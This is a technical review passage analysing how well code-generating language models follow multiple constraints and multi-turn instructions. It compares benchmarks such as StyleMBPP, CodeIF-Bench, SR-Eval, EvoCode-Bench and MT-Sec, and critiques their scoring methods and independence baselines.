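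Adding a constraint changes the mix of constraints as well as their number. *A Hierarchical and Evolvable Benchmark for Fine-Grained Code Instruction Following* shows how much the mix matters by also testing six models from 2024 and 2025 on 1,526 tasks with a single constraint each.

| Category | Average of six models | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Qwen3-1.7B (April 2025) | Checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
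| Environment (language, version, libraries) | 73.6% | 74.8% | 66.9% | mostly rules |
| Code context | 71.3% | 78.3% | 60.0% | judge model |
| Exemplar (imitating sample code) | 58.8% | 75.4% | 33.8% | judge model |
| Algorithm | 54.7% | 63.0% | 42.4% | judge model |
| Scenario | 52.3% | 71.7% | 28.3% | judge model |
| Coding style | 51.8% | 58.8% | 44.2% | mostly rules |
| Data structure | 49.3% | 50.3% | 41.8% | rules |
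| Interface specification | 46.8% | 51.7% | 39.9% | mostly rules |
| Code quality | 33.0% | 67.0% | 2.0% | judge model |

The averages come from the paper's text. Recalculating them from its per-model results changes some by up to about 2.5 points, but environment still has the highest average and code quality the lowest. Their different checkers may account for part of the gap.

Suppose a prompt starts with an environment constraint, which the average model meets 73.6% of the time, and then adds a code-quality constraint, which it meets 33.0% of the time. The per-constraint rate falls to 53.3% even though the model meets each one as often as it would alone. Expected full compliance is 24%, compared with 54% for two environment constraints.

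MultiCodeIF's multi-level results avoid this extreme case by staying within one category, but a limit on a structure's size may still be harder to meet than a requirement to use that structure. Wen and colleagues found very low success on quantity constraints in their tests of coding agents. GPT-4o's averages in MultiCodeIF are consistent with the added constraints being harder and the model following the earlier ones as well as before. On average, it met 1.43 of three constraints at L3 and 1.70 of four at L4. If it still met the first three as often at L4, it met the fourth 27% of the time. The same calculation gives 44% for both the second and third constraints, compared with an observed 54.5% for the first.

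But the opposite account also fits the average rates per level. If the fourth constraint was as easy as the first, compliance with the other three must have fallen from 47.7% to about 38%. To tell which account is right, we would need separate results for each constraint at each level.

### Tracking one constraint as the list grows

A cleaner experiment would keep the task and one constraint fixed, add other compatible constraints in random order, and score the fixed constraint at every list length. For `total(prices)`, the fixed constraint could be that every parameter must be annotated. The experimenter would give this constraint alone, then with one randomly chosen constraint, then with two, and so on, generating several programs each time. Stricter scoring could not explain a decline in annotated parameters, because only one constraint is scored. Nor could a change in that constraint's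 own difficulty, because the constraint stays the same. Repeating the procedure with each constraint as the fixed one would show whether compliance falls for all of them. Recording which constraints were added would show whether one of them causes most of the decline.

SWE-IF comes close to this design because its rules appear in random order. GPT-4o met a rule 77.5% of the time when it was the only rule, and met the first of five rules 78.8% of the time. Adding four rules therefore did not measurably reduce compliance with the first, but compliance fell for rules further down the list.

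McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, tracked one fixed rule in a different setting. Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026), running in the Claude Code agent, had to begin every function it wrote or changed with the comment `// @tracked`. Compliance was 60.0% when the configuration file containing this rule had 25 lines, 65.2% at 100 lines, 67.7% at 250 and 64.0% at 500, with no detectable effect of length. The added lines were general project guidance, not a counted list of constraints, so the result is only indirect evidence about accumulation. Comparisons must also keep the task fixed, because compliance over all the main experiments was 84.4% when the agent built a button component and 45.1% when it reworked a sidebar.

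### The same style rules alone and together

The most direct evidence on code comes from StyleMBPP, a benchmark that Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025), in *When Instructions Multiply*, built from 500 basic Python problems. Each problem appears six times, with one to six style rules, for a total of 3,000 prompts. The rules are:

- include the MIT License notice, a standard open-source licence text;
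- indent with exactly two spaces;
- give each function a docstring;
- avoid comparing with `True`, `False` or `None` by `==` or `!=`;
- keep lines to 79 characters;
- use variable names of at least three characters.

Programs check every rule, and the six rules are compatible. The last column below is again calculated by raising the per-constraint rate to the sixth power.

| Model | Per-constraint rate, 1 rule | 6 rules | Full compliance, 6 rules | Expected from independence |
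|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024 version) | 93% | 94% | 68% | 69% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (2024) | 97% | 82% | 13% | 30% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024 version) | 96% | 80% | 1% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025 version) | 92% | 74% | 1% | 16% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort (January 2025) | 95% | 87% | 37% | 43% |

Stricter scoring alone would produce GPT-4o's fall from 93% to 68%. When given each rule alone, GPT-4o meets four of them almost always, the line-length rule 86.8% of the time and the variable-name rule 79.4% of the time. Multiplying the six rates gives 68%, which matches the observed result.

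The other models do lose compliance. Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed the line-length rule in 97% of programs when it was the only rule and in 2% when the other five were added. Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 99% to 20%. These drops also explain why full compliance is so far below the expected rate. The formula *p<sup>k</sup>* assumes that all constraints are equally difficult, but an average of 80% can include one rule that the model almost always breaks, and full compliance can never exceed the rate for that rule.

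Harada and colleagues attribute the collapse to certain rules becoming harder to follow as the number of rules grows. A clash between the line-length rule and one other rule would produce much the same numbers. If the benchmark draws its rules evenly, any given pair is absent from 93% of prompts with two rules, 80% with three, 60% with four, 33% with five and none with six. Claude's full-compliance rates are 84%, 67%, 48%, 29% and 1%, a little below those shares except with six rules. The other rule could plausibly be the licence rule. The licence, in its usual layout, has a line of 78 characters, which becomes 80 when a Python comment adds a hash sign and a space. A model can follow both rules by wrapping the line, but one that copies the licence from memory will break the limit. In that case, the number of rules matters mainly because longer lists are more likely to contain both rules.

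Kutomanov uses the same line-length figures to argue that such data cannot distinguish a limit on how many instructions a model can follow from the added difficulty of satisfying the constraints together. He proposes using equally difficult instructions that each govern a separate part of the answer. In his experiment, each rule replaces one word with another in a meaningless text. GPT-4o mini (2024) could handle about 37 or 38 such rules while making 95% of the replacements correctly, or 18 to 19 when every word needed replacing. This shows a real limit on the number of instructions, but it is far above the four to six constraints at which full compliance drops steeply in the code benchmarks. These capacities do not carry over directly to code, because code constraints demand more than replacing a word.

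### Predicting compliance from the number of rules

Harada and colleagues also tested how well simple formulas predict full compliance on StyleMBPP, using six models from 2024. The table gives the average error as a share of outputs, so 0.31 means 31 percentage points.

| Prediction method | Error, 3 rules | Error, 6 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Product of each rule's rate when given alone | 0.15 | 0.31 |
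| Product of each rule's rate when given with the others | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Beta-binomial model | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| Logistic regression on the number of rules | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Logistic regression on the number and identity of the rules | 0.05 | 0.03 |

The first two methods both assume independence and differ only in the success rates they multiply. The first method's large error confirms that many models follow a rule less often when it appears with other rules than when it appears alone. The second method is nearly exact with six rules, but it needs each rule's success rate from other prompts with the same number of rules, so it can't predict compliance for an untested number of rules. Its accuracy is also easy to achieve here, because four of the six models comply fully in 2% of programs or fewer, and a single success rate near zero brings the product near zero.

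The beta-binomial model lets the probability of success vary from case to case, so it can account for clustering, which makes full compliance more common than *p<sup>k</sup>*. The model cannot represent one rule that fails almost every time, which makes full compliance rarer than *p<sup>k</sup>*.

Logistic regression fits a curve to the observed full-compliance rates:

$$\log\frac{F_n}{1-F_n} = a + bn$$

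Here *n* is the number of rules, and *a* and *b* are constants fitted separately to each model's results. About 300 sample prompts, 50 for each number of rules, are enough for a stable estimate. The test prompts contain different problems from the training prompts. But only one combination of six rules is possible, so the low error with six rules does not show that the method works on unfamiliar combinations.

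Predictions beyond the tested lengths are less reliable. When the regression was fitted only to prompts with up to three rules, its average error on six-rule prompts was 0.14, and its predictions correlated with the models' actual results at only 0.28. With data on up to five rules, the error fell to 0.09 and the correlation rose to 0.92. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet illustrate the difficulty. GPT-4o follows every rule 86% of the time with two rules, 76% with three and 68% with six, while Claude's rates are 84%, 67% and 1%.

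Even when a curve fits well, the fall it shows depends on the checker. On ManyIFEval, the companion benchmark for ordinary writing, 57.4% of answers with five instructions and 21.3% with ten complied fully according to rule-based checks. With GPT-4o as the judge, the rates were 81.5% and 65.7%. A curve fitted to GPT-4o's verdicts would therefore show a fall less than half as large.

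## Adding a constraint at each turn

In a conversation, the model revises a program it has already written, so each new message can lead it to break something that worked. Benchmarks that add one instruction per turn report steep falls in compliance. Much of the fall seems to come from cumulative scoring and the order of the instructions. The evidence that models lose constraints they once met is weaker than the headline figures suggest.

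### Nine types of instruction from code reviews

Wang and colleagues modelled CodeIF-Bench's follow-up messages on code review, in which one programmer reads another's code and asks for changes. An algorithm picked 500 varied comments from a collection of real reviews, and GPT-4o condensed each into a general requirement. Two engineers then removed requirements that no test could verify, merged duplicates and clarified vague ones, which left nine types of requirement. The examples below, for `total(prices)`, do not come from the benchmark.

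| Type | Possible instruction for `total(prices)` |
|---|---|
| Input-output conditions | Accept only a list and return a `float` |
| Exception handling | Raise `TypeError` with the message "bad price" |
| Edge cases | Return 0 for an empty list |
| Functionality extension | Add an optional discount |
| Annotation coverage | Annotate every parameter |
| Code complexity | Use at most three branches |
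| Code standard | Follow PEP 8, Python's style guide |
| Context usage verification | Call the project's own `parse_price` function |
| Context usage correctness | Call it with the right arguments and use its result properly |

The last two types need a surrounding project, so standalone functions receive only the first seven.

CodeIF-Bench has two designs. The earlier one has 122 tasks and 879 instructions. Seventy of the tasks are standalone functions, 50 from MBPP (the set of basic Python problems behind StyleMBPP) and 20 from real projects. At each turn, the program passes only if it passes the task's own tests and the tests for every instruction so far. The July 2025 design has 124 tasks and 964 instructions, and it replaces this pass-or-fail score with IA, CA and IFR. In its "static" conversations, the instructions arrive in a preset order, whether or not the model met the previous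 ones.

The tests are strict. In one published example, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model violated the instruction because it raised `ValueError` under the right condition but with the wrong message.

### Results on standalone functions

In the earlier design, all nine models scored 16 to 24.5 percentage points lower in conversations than on a prompt containing the task and a single instruction. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) fell from 50.9% to 26.4%, GPT-4o (2024) from 47.3% to 29.1% and DeepSeek-V3 (first released in December 2024) from 45.1% to 28.1%. Models also had to pass more tests in the conversations, so the declines partly reflect stricter scoring.

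In the later design, which reports scores for each turn, DeepSeek-V3's CA falls from 52.9% at turn 1, when the model has only the task, to 3.0% at turn 7. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's falls from 60.0% to 19.3%. IA averages about 60% for both models, so they usually follow the newest instruction, but by turn 7 few of their programs satisfy every instruction in the conversation.

The two models rank differently under the two designs. DeepSeek-V3 was slightly ahead of Claude in the earlier conversations, but at turn 7 of the later ones Claude's CA was more than six times DeepSeek-V3's. Both models fail the basic task on at least 40% of the functions before any constraint is added. If a model never fixes a failing function, that function counts as a failure in a cumulative score at every later turn, even if it follows all the added instructions.

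### What CA measures

Some CA values for standalone functions are too low to be an average fraction, as are some for the tasks that draw on other code in the same file. An average fraction can't be less than IA divided by the turn number, so DeepSeek-V3's CA at turn 7 should be at least 5.4%, but the published value is 3.0%. The discrepancy is clearer in the results for two smaller models from 2023.

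| Turn | DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B: IA | CA | Lowest CA the definition allows | CodeLlama-7B: IA | CA | Lowest CA the definition allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.1% | 37.1% | 37.1% | 35.7% | 27.1% | 35.7% |
| 2 | 64.3% | 42.9% | 32.1% | 47.1% | 30.0% | 23.6% |
| 3 | 70.0% | 30.0% | 23.3% | 64.3% | 15.7% | 21.4% |
| 4 | 51.4% | 14.3% | 12.9% | 52.9% | 8.6% | 13.2% |
| 5 | 47.1% | 10.0% | 9.4% | 44.3% | 4.3% | 8.9% |
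| 6 | 70.6% | 4.3% | 11.8% | 83.8% | 0.0% | 14.0% |
| 7 | 59.2% | 11.9% | 8.5% | 64.8% | 0.0% | 9.3% |

At turn 6, CodeLlama-7B follows the newest instruction in 83.8% of tasks but has a CA of zero. These results could both be true if CA credits a program only when it passes every test so far.

The published decimals also suggest that CA is scored all-or-nothing. With 70 tasks, an all-or-nothing score must be a multiple of 1/70. An average of fractions could fall between those values. At turn 6 it would be a multiple of 1/420, and only one in six of those is also a multiple of 1/70. Every published CA value for standalone functions from turn 2 to turn 6 is a multiple of 1/70. The earlier design's pooled tests give this kind of score, so the later CA may have kept the old calculation under a new definition. This is an inference from the published values, as Wang and colleagues do not say so.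 All-or-nothing scoring does not explain why CodeLlama-7B's IA and CA differ by 8.6 points at turn 1, when there is only one thing to test and the two should be equal.

If CA is really a full-compliance rate, it can be compared with the independence baseline. A model that passed each of seven tests 60% of the time, independently, would pass all seven in about 2.8% of tasks. DeepSeek-V3's 3.0% is almost the same, so its fall does not by itself show that the model broke constraints it had met earlier. Claude's 19.3% is far above the baseline, probably because its successes cluster in the easier tasks. Clustering should raise DeepSeek-V3's rate too, so the model may have broken some constraints it had met earlier, but CA does not measure how many.

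The turn-7 values also look unreliable. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, a much smaller and older model than DeepSeek-V3, scores 11.9% to DeepSeek-V3's 3.0%, which is consistent with 8 and 2 tasks out of 67. One turn earlier, the smaller model's CA was 4.3%, or 3 of 70. Under all-or-nothing scoring, at least five of its programs must have satisfied a constraint at turn 7 that they had failed at turn 6, without any feedback, unless the turn-7 score leaves out some of the older tests.

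### Turn number and instruction type

The preset order ties each turn to a type of instruction. Wang and colleagues note that turns 5, 7 and 8 coincide with types that models follow poorly. Across the benchmark, models do poorly on annotation coverage, code standard and functionality extension. A low score at turn 7 could therefore mean that seven turns are too many, or that the turn 7 instruction is hard to follow at any point in a conversation.

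IA does not show the steady decline that would favour the first explanation. Averaged over DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B and the 7- and 13-billion-parameter CodeLlama models, it is 50% at turn 2, 60% at turn 3, 50% at turn 4, 47% at turn 5, 69% at turn 6, 55% at turn 7 and 30% at turn 8. The highest value comes at turn 6, two turns before the lowest. Differences between instructions can easily produce this pattern, but growing difficulty with each turn would not.

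The same confusion affects CA, because a program that fails the newest instruction cannot pass every test. DeepSeek-V3's IA at turn 7 is about 38%, so its CA at that turn could not have been higher even if it had kept every earlier constraint.

Changing the order of instructions between conversations would separate the effect of instruction type from the effect of turn number. With seven types, seven orders are enough for each type to appear once at every turn. The average for each turn would then cover the same mix of types, so any remaining decline would be due to the turn number. A benchmark would have to leave out or adapt instructions that only make sense after another one.

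### The forgetting ratio

Wang and colleagues found that IFR rises as the conversation goes on. A rising IFR is better evidence of lost compliance than a falling CA, because IFR counts an instruction as forgotten only if the code once met it. Each newly met instruction also enlarges the denominator, so the ratio rises only when more instructions are forgotten.

Inconsistency alone would not make IFR rise either. Suppose a model meets each instruction with the same probability *q* at every turn, regardless of earlier turns. On average, it would then break a share 1 − *q* of the instructions it had met before, whether at turn 3 or turn 8.

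IFR would rise somewhat over a conversation even if the model became no worse at keeping constraints, because instructions differ in difficulty. Early on, the instructions that the code has met are mostly easy ones. Later they also include hard ones that the code met once by luck, and these are the most likely to fail again. The type of instruction also matters. A late request to reduce complexity may require rewriting the whole function, which puts every earlier constraint at risk, while a request for comments should not change the program's behaviour.

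### Requirements that build on each other

*SR-Eval* (Zhan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) instead splits complete programming tasks into steps. It has 443 tasks in Python and Java, each with two to five turns, for a total of 1,857 turns. One language-model agent divides a finished specification into a core requirement and several additions, a second criticises the division, and a third works out which steps depend on which and orders them. Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) then writes reference code and tests for every turn. The tests for a turn must fail on the previous turn's reference code, so a model cannot pass by leaving a correct program unchanged.

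Most steps in SR-Eval add a feature, handle an edge case or adjust the design, so it provides little evidence about style rules. As a control, it compares a basic setting, where the conversation contains the model's own earlier code, with a "golden" setting, where reference code replaces it. The averages below, calculated from the published results, cover eleven configurations of 2025 models, including DeepSeek-V3.1, GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-Coder-480B, on tasks that ask for a single function. Each turn has its own tests, so the scores are closer to IA than to CA.

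| Functions and history | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java, model's own code | 59.1% | 54.0% | 47.9% | 46.0% | 43.5% |
| Java, reference code | 59.3% | 65.8% | 66.4% | 63.0% | 57.0% |
| Python, model's own code | 49.6% | 56.7% | 44.7% | 44.3% | 46.8% |
| Python, reference code | 51.5% | 73.0% | 65.6% | 63.2% | 65.5% |

On the Java functions, accuracy falls by almost 16 points over five turns when models build on their own code, and by about 2 points over the same number of turns when they build on the reference code. In Python, the second turn is easier than the first, and accuracy changes little after the third. Not every task has five turns. Judging from the totals, 109 Java functions and only 34 Python functions reach turn 5, so the last column covers a different set of tasks from the first.

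There is no earlier code at turn 1, so the two settings should give the same result, and any difference between them gives a rough idea of the noise. DeepSeek-V3.1 in its reasoning mode solved 46.5% of the Python functions in one setting and 52.1% in the other.

Zhan and colleagues suggest that models struggle to maintain the growing context and to correct errors across turns, and recommend systematic code review to stop errors accumulating. Another of their comparisons raises doubts about how much harm faulty code in the prompt does. They gave DeepSeek-V3.1's reasoning mode all the instructions so far but none of its earlier code, so it had to write the program afresh at every turn. Its average accuracy was 46.6% on Python functions and 52.8% on Java functions, against 46.7% and 52.5% with the full conversation, so this model's earlier code did no measurable harm on average. The reference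 code may help mainly because it contains working solutions to earlier steps that later tests depend on. It may also reveal conventions that the tests rely on, since the same model wrote the reference code and the tests.

Completion rates fit that explanation. DeepSeek-V3.1 without reasoning passed every turn in 20.4% of the Python tasks, the best result of the eleven. Reference code raised its average accuracy per turn from 50.6% to 65.4% but left its completion rate at 20.4%. A model completes a task only by passing every turn, so until its first failure its own code already works and the reference code adds little. The extra successes came in tasks where the model failed at another turn. SR-Eval's decline therefore comes largely from early failures carrying over into later tests, rather than from new code breaking constraints that earlier code met.

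When the function belongs to a larger project, how accuracy changes from turn to turn depends on the language. GPT-5-mini's accuracy on the Python projects was 34.8% at turn 1 and 40.0% at turn 5, yet it completed only 6.7% of those tasks. On the Java projects, accuracy fell to zero by turn 5 in every configuration when the model worked from its own code, but reached 75% in several when it worked from reference code. Only four Java tasks have a fifth turn, so 75% means three tasks.

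### Coding agents over longer conversations

*EvoCode-Bench* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that keep working in the same project files for 5 to 15 rounds. It has 26 tasks with 227 rounds in total, covering areas such as data engineering, security and compilers. The instructions describe what the program should do, and the tests run the program without inspecting its internal design. Each round's tests cover the new requirement and every older one that still applies. Every task also contains at least one correction and one conflict with an earlier requirement, so the agent has to revise behaviour as well as add to it.

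The main score, MT@4, stops at the first failure, so an agent gets no credit for the rounds after it. Each agent makes four attempts at a task, and a round counts if any attempt reaches and passes it. A second score, SR, starts each round from correct reference code and averages the results, much like SR-Eval's golden setting. Shen and colleagues tested 13 agents built on models available by May 2026.

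For most agents, SR is 22 to 40 points higher than MT@4. Shen and colleagues interpret the gap as a sign that the ability to follow a single instruction is not enough to maintain a project. But stopping at the first failure lowers a score even if an agent works as well on its own code as on reference code. The third column below shows the size of this effect for a nine-round task, close to the benchmark's average length, assuming the agent passes each round with probability equal to its SR. The lower figure assumes that all four attempts fail at the same round, and the higher figure assumes that they succeed and fail independently.

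| Model | SR | Expected MT@4 from SR alone | Observed MT@4 | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.7% | 33–69% | 54.0% | 42.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.4% | 30–64% | 52.4% | 38.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.9% | 37–74% | 44.0% | 34.6% |
| GLM-5.1 | 63.9% | 19–45% | 36.2% | 15.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 56.4% | 14–35% | 30.6% | 19.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 44.1% | 9–23% | 4.6% | 0.0% |

The stronger agents all score within their ranges, so the gap between their two scores does not show that building on their own code made them worse. Qwen3.5-397B scores below its range. Agents must build a substantial system in the first round of each task, and Shen and colleagues found that weaker agents tend to fail early, so an average over all rounds probably overstates a weaker agent's chance of passing the first.

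Opus 4.6 has the highest SR of the 13 agents but the third-highest MT@4. Where its MT@4 falls within its range suggests that its four attempts often failed at similar points, or that it did worse when building on its own code than on the reference code. The two scores are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

By round 5, the pass rate across agents is less than half its value at round 1. When scoring stops at the first failure, the pass rate can only stay level or fall. It would halve by round 5 if 84% of the agents still in a task passed each further round (0.84^4 ≈ 0.50). DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B keeps 27% of its turn-1 score by turn 5 of CodeIF-Bench, while the SR-Eval configurations keep 74% on Java functions. SR-Eval's milder decline is expected because it scores each turn separately. The difference between the other two benchmarks' results is weak evidence about progress since 2023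 because their tasks, tests and tools all differ.

How the user states requirements may also matter. Opus 4.7 scored 82.1% on tasks that keep lasting requirements in a project document and 41.8% on tasks where terse follow-ups come after a detailed first message. However, there are only four tasks of the first kind and 16 of the second, and the comparison does not control for differences in the programming work.

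Schmid notes in *Evaluating Agents Beyond the First Prompt* that agents frequently pass more than 80% of the individual checks in a round that the benchmark scores as a failure, and that faults in the test infrastructure can corrupt scores. At least one published result looks suspicious. MiMo-V2.5 scores 7.9% on SR, less than half its 17.3% on MT@4, even though SR supplies the agent with correct code for all earlier rounds.

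## The same constraints with more turns or a longer context

As a conversation goes on, the number of constraints, the number of messages and the length of the text usually grow together. To separate their effects, experiments must keep the requirements fixed and change only how the model receives them. In such experiments, splitting one specification over several messages makes the code considerably worse. Longer input alone usually does much less harm to stronger models' code, at least up to about 30,000 tokens.

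### Splitting one specification over several messages

The smallest change of this kind moves one instruction from the first message to the second, which Wang and colleagues tested with the earlier design of CodeIF-Bench. GPT-4-Turbo (2023) scored 36.6% when the instruction came with the task and 34.3% when it came one turn later. GPT-4o's (2024) score rose from 30.9% to 32.4%. With 879 instructions, each rate has a standard error of at least 1.6 points, so neither change is clearly different from zero.

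The loss is much larger when the first message leaves out part of the task. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) split complete instructions into pieces called shards. The first shard gives the general aim, and each later shard adds one detail. For `total(prices)`, the first message might ask only for a function that adds up prices, and a later one might mention that some prices are strings. GPT-4o mini simulated the user, choosing which shard to reveal next and rewording it to fit the conversation.

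The code tasks come from HumanEval and LiveCodeBench. Each of 15 models attempted every task ten times in each of three forms: the original prompt, a single prompt listing all the shards, and a conversation that revealed at most one shard per turn. The single prompt listing the shards is the control. It has the same wording as the shards in the conversation but no extra turns, so any further loss in the conversation comes from the turns.

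| Model | Original prompt | Shards joined in one prompt | One shard per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 88.4% | 82.9% | 61.3% |
| GPT-4.1 (April 2025) | 96.6% | 88.7% | 72.6% |
| o3 (April 2025) | 86.4% | 87.2% | 53.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 78.0% | 76.2% | 65.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 97.4% | 95.7% | 68.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 99.4% | 97.1% | 70.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (December 2024) | 72.0% | 52.7% | 51.6% |
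| Average of all 15 models | 72.1% | 65.6% | 50.6% |

On average, success falls by about 21 points between the original prompt and the conversation. About 70% of that loss comes from the turns, and the rest already appears in the joined prompt. Laban and Hayashi report that models keep 95.1% of their performance with joined shards across six kinds of task, but the averages in the table give 91% for code alone. The split between rewording and turns varies widely by model. Almost all of Llama 3.3 70B's loss comes from the rewording and only about one point from the turns, while o3 loses nothing to the rewording and 34 points to the turns.

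These losses occur even though the scoring favours the conversations. A conversation counts as a success as soon as any attempt passes the tests, so a model can have several tries. Errors by the simulated user or other automated parts disadvantaged the model in fewer than 2% of the conversations that Laban and Hayashi inspected.

In a follow-up with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, Laban and Hayashi divided 31 instructions from several tasks into two to eight shards each. Both models did worse with just two shards, and more shards, and therefore more turns, made little further difference. So an incomplete first message seems to matter more than the number of messages after it. That may also be why Wang and colleagues found so little change over two turns, since their first message contained a complete task.

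Laban and Hayashi describe the loss mainly as a rise in unreliability, which they define as the gap between a model's 90th- and 10th-percentile scores on the same instruction. Over all six tasks, the 90th-percentile score fell by 16% and the gap more than doubled. For pass-or-fail tasks such as code, these measures add little information beyond the average score. If a model passes five of ten runs on an instruction, its 90th-percentile score is perfect and its 10th-percentile score is zero. A model whose pass rate drops from nearly 100% to 50% will therefore look unreliable whatever the cause.

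### Why split instructions do harm

Laban and Hayashi propose four causes. Models attempt a full answer too early and fill the gaps with assumptions. They then rely too heavily on their earlier, incorrect attempts. They also give the first and last messages too much weight relative to those in between. Finally, their long replies introduce further assumptions, which the models may later confuse with the user's requirements. The last cause might explain why reasoning did not help o3 and DeepSeek-R1, whose replies were on average 33% longer than those of the other models.

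Losing track of the user's messages does not fully explain the drop, since restating them only partly restored GPT-4o's performance. Laban and Hayashi tested this on four tasks, including code, by adding a final message that repeated every shard. GPT-4o's average rose from 59.1% to 76.6%, still well below the 90.9% it reached with the joined prompt. The final message contained all the requirements in both cases, so the remaining gap must come from the conversation before it.

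Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that the loss comes from a gap between what users intend and what models take them to mean, not from a lack of capability. The joined-prompt control supports part of this argument, because the same models solve most of the same tasks once they have all the details. But asking about a missing detail or dropping a wrong guess is also a capability, so the disagreement is partly about what counts as a capability.

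Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, repeated the experiment with newer models and directly tested the role of earlier replies. Across six task types, the average loss was 13.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna (2026), 16.4 for Grok 4.5 (2026), 19.3 for GPT-4o, 21.1 for DeepSeek V3.2 (2025) and 22.4 for Qwen3-14B (2025). The loss persists in the two newest models, though it is smaller than GPT-4o's. On code, the loss varied widely by model.

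Li and colleagues then took the finished conversations, replaced every reply before the last with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again. This raised the average score on function calls by 22.3 points but lowered the score on code by 13.3 points, so the earlier replies were on balance useful for code. In SR-Eval, removing earlier code had made almost no difference to DeepSeek-V3.1. Neither coding result suggests that a model's own code usually harms its later answers, although a particular reply can.

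To look for such replies, Li and colleagues selected conversations that had gone worse than the single prompt and replaced one reply at a time, letting the model continue from there. In 76 of 157 failed conversations on pass-or-fail tasks, at least one replacement led to success. Some of these successes are probably due to chance, because each conversation had about six attempts, and when Li and colleagues ran 60 of the most influential replacements three times, only 43 had the same kind of effect each time.

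### Security requirements over three turns

*Benchmarking Correctness and Security in Multi-Turn Code Generation* (Rawal, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar comparison for secure code. Its benchmark, MT-Sec, starts from 792 single prompts in six programming languages, each linked to a known type of vulnerability. GPT-4o turned every prompt into three three-turn conversations. In one, the user expands a simple program step by step; in another, the user changes earlier decisions; and in the third, the user asks for a cleaner structure. The same correctness and security tests apply to the final code in every version. Three security experts checked the conversations, and Rawal and colleagues rewrote those that had lost information or did not fit their type.

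The first four numeric columns give the share of programs that were both correct and secure. The last two, calculated from the published rates, give the share of correct programs that failed a security test.

| Model | One prompt | Expansion | Editing | Restructuring | Insecure among correct, one prompt | Insecure among correct, expansion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 51.4% | 34.9% | 40.0% | 44.3% | 17% | 25% |
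| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 51.9% | 30.8% | 41.7% | 47.7% | 20% | 32% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 44.7% | 30.2% | 39.0% | 44.7% | 20% | 32% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39.8% | 26.1% | 37.0% | 40.3% | 20% | 33% |
| GPT-4o | 42.7% | 26.7% | 29.4% | 35.6% | 17% | 28% |

Most of the decline comes from programs that no longer work. GPT-5 loses 16.5 points under expansion, and the share of its programs that pass the correctness tests drops by 15.5 points. The programs that still work are also less secure. For Claude Opus 4, the share of working programs that are insecure rises from about one in five to almost one in three.

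In one example, the task was to write a function that signs a message using a named hashing algorithm and raises `ValueError` if the algorithm is insecure. Qwen3-8B (2025) did this correctly from a single prompt. In the three-turn version, the user fixed the algorithm as SHA-256 in the first two messages, then asked for a choice of algorithms and stated the security requirement again in the third. The model's function then accepted insecure algorithms. The requirement was in the newest message, so it can't have been lost in a long history. Rawal and colleagues suggest that the model prioritized flexibility when it moved from a fixed design to a general one.

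In a second example, the prompt only implied a requirement. It said that a chat function had to reject messages that exceeded "established limits", but not what those limits were. o3 limited both the number and the size of messages when it worked from one prompt, but only the number when the task was spread over three turns.

The conversations contain intermediate requests that the original prompts lack, so the comparison does not hold the requirements completely fixed. As a control, Rawal and colleagues joined the three expansion messages into one prompt and tested three models on a subset of the benchmark. The share of correct and secure programs was as follows:

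| Model | Original prompt | Three messages joined | Three turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini (April 2025) | 56.8% | 51.8% | 38.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 53.5% | 49.8% | 38.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning (2025) | 52.5% | 49.6% | 36.4% |

The turns account for 72% to 82% of the loss, close to the 70% in the experiment by Laban and Hayashi. A difference in scoring may inflate this share. For expansion conversations, the tests run on the combined code from all three turns, so faulty code from an early turn could break a good final answer, which can't happen with a single prompt.

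In a second control, two unrelated programming requests came before the real task. These conversations averaged about 566 tokens, longer than the expansion conversations, yet o4-mini scored 58%, slightly above its single-prompt result. Qwen3-8B lost 6 points with unrelated turns and 12 with related ones. Most of the harm therefore comes from the related turns, although a few hundred tokens are far too few to test the effect of a long context.

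MT-Sec gives only weak evidence on what happens after the third turn, because Rawal and colleagues extended only 50 expansion tasks to five, seven and ten turns. Between three turns and ten, o4-mini's score fell from 48% to 38%, DeepSeek-V3's from 36% to 32%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 50% to 46%. The 4-point drops for DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash are each a difference of two programs.

The MT-Sec abstract gives a drop of 20–27%, which best fits the results for coding agents under expansion. GPT-5 lost 21.1 points in the Codex agent, 25.3 in OpenHands and 27.3 in Aider, compared with 16.5 without an agent. Some of these extra failures come from the tools rather than the requirements. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning scored 7.0% in Aider when it had to write its changes as search-and-replace blocks, which Aider often could not apply, and 31.7% when it rewrote the whole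 file each time.

### Standalone functions and repository code

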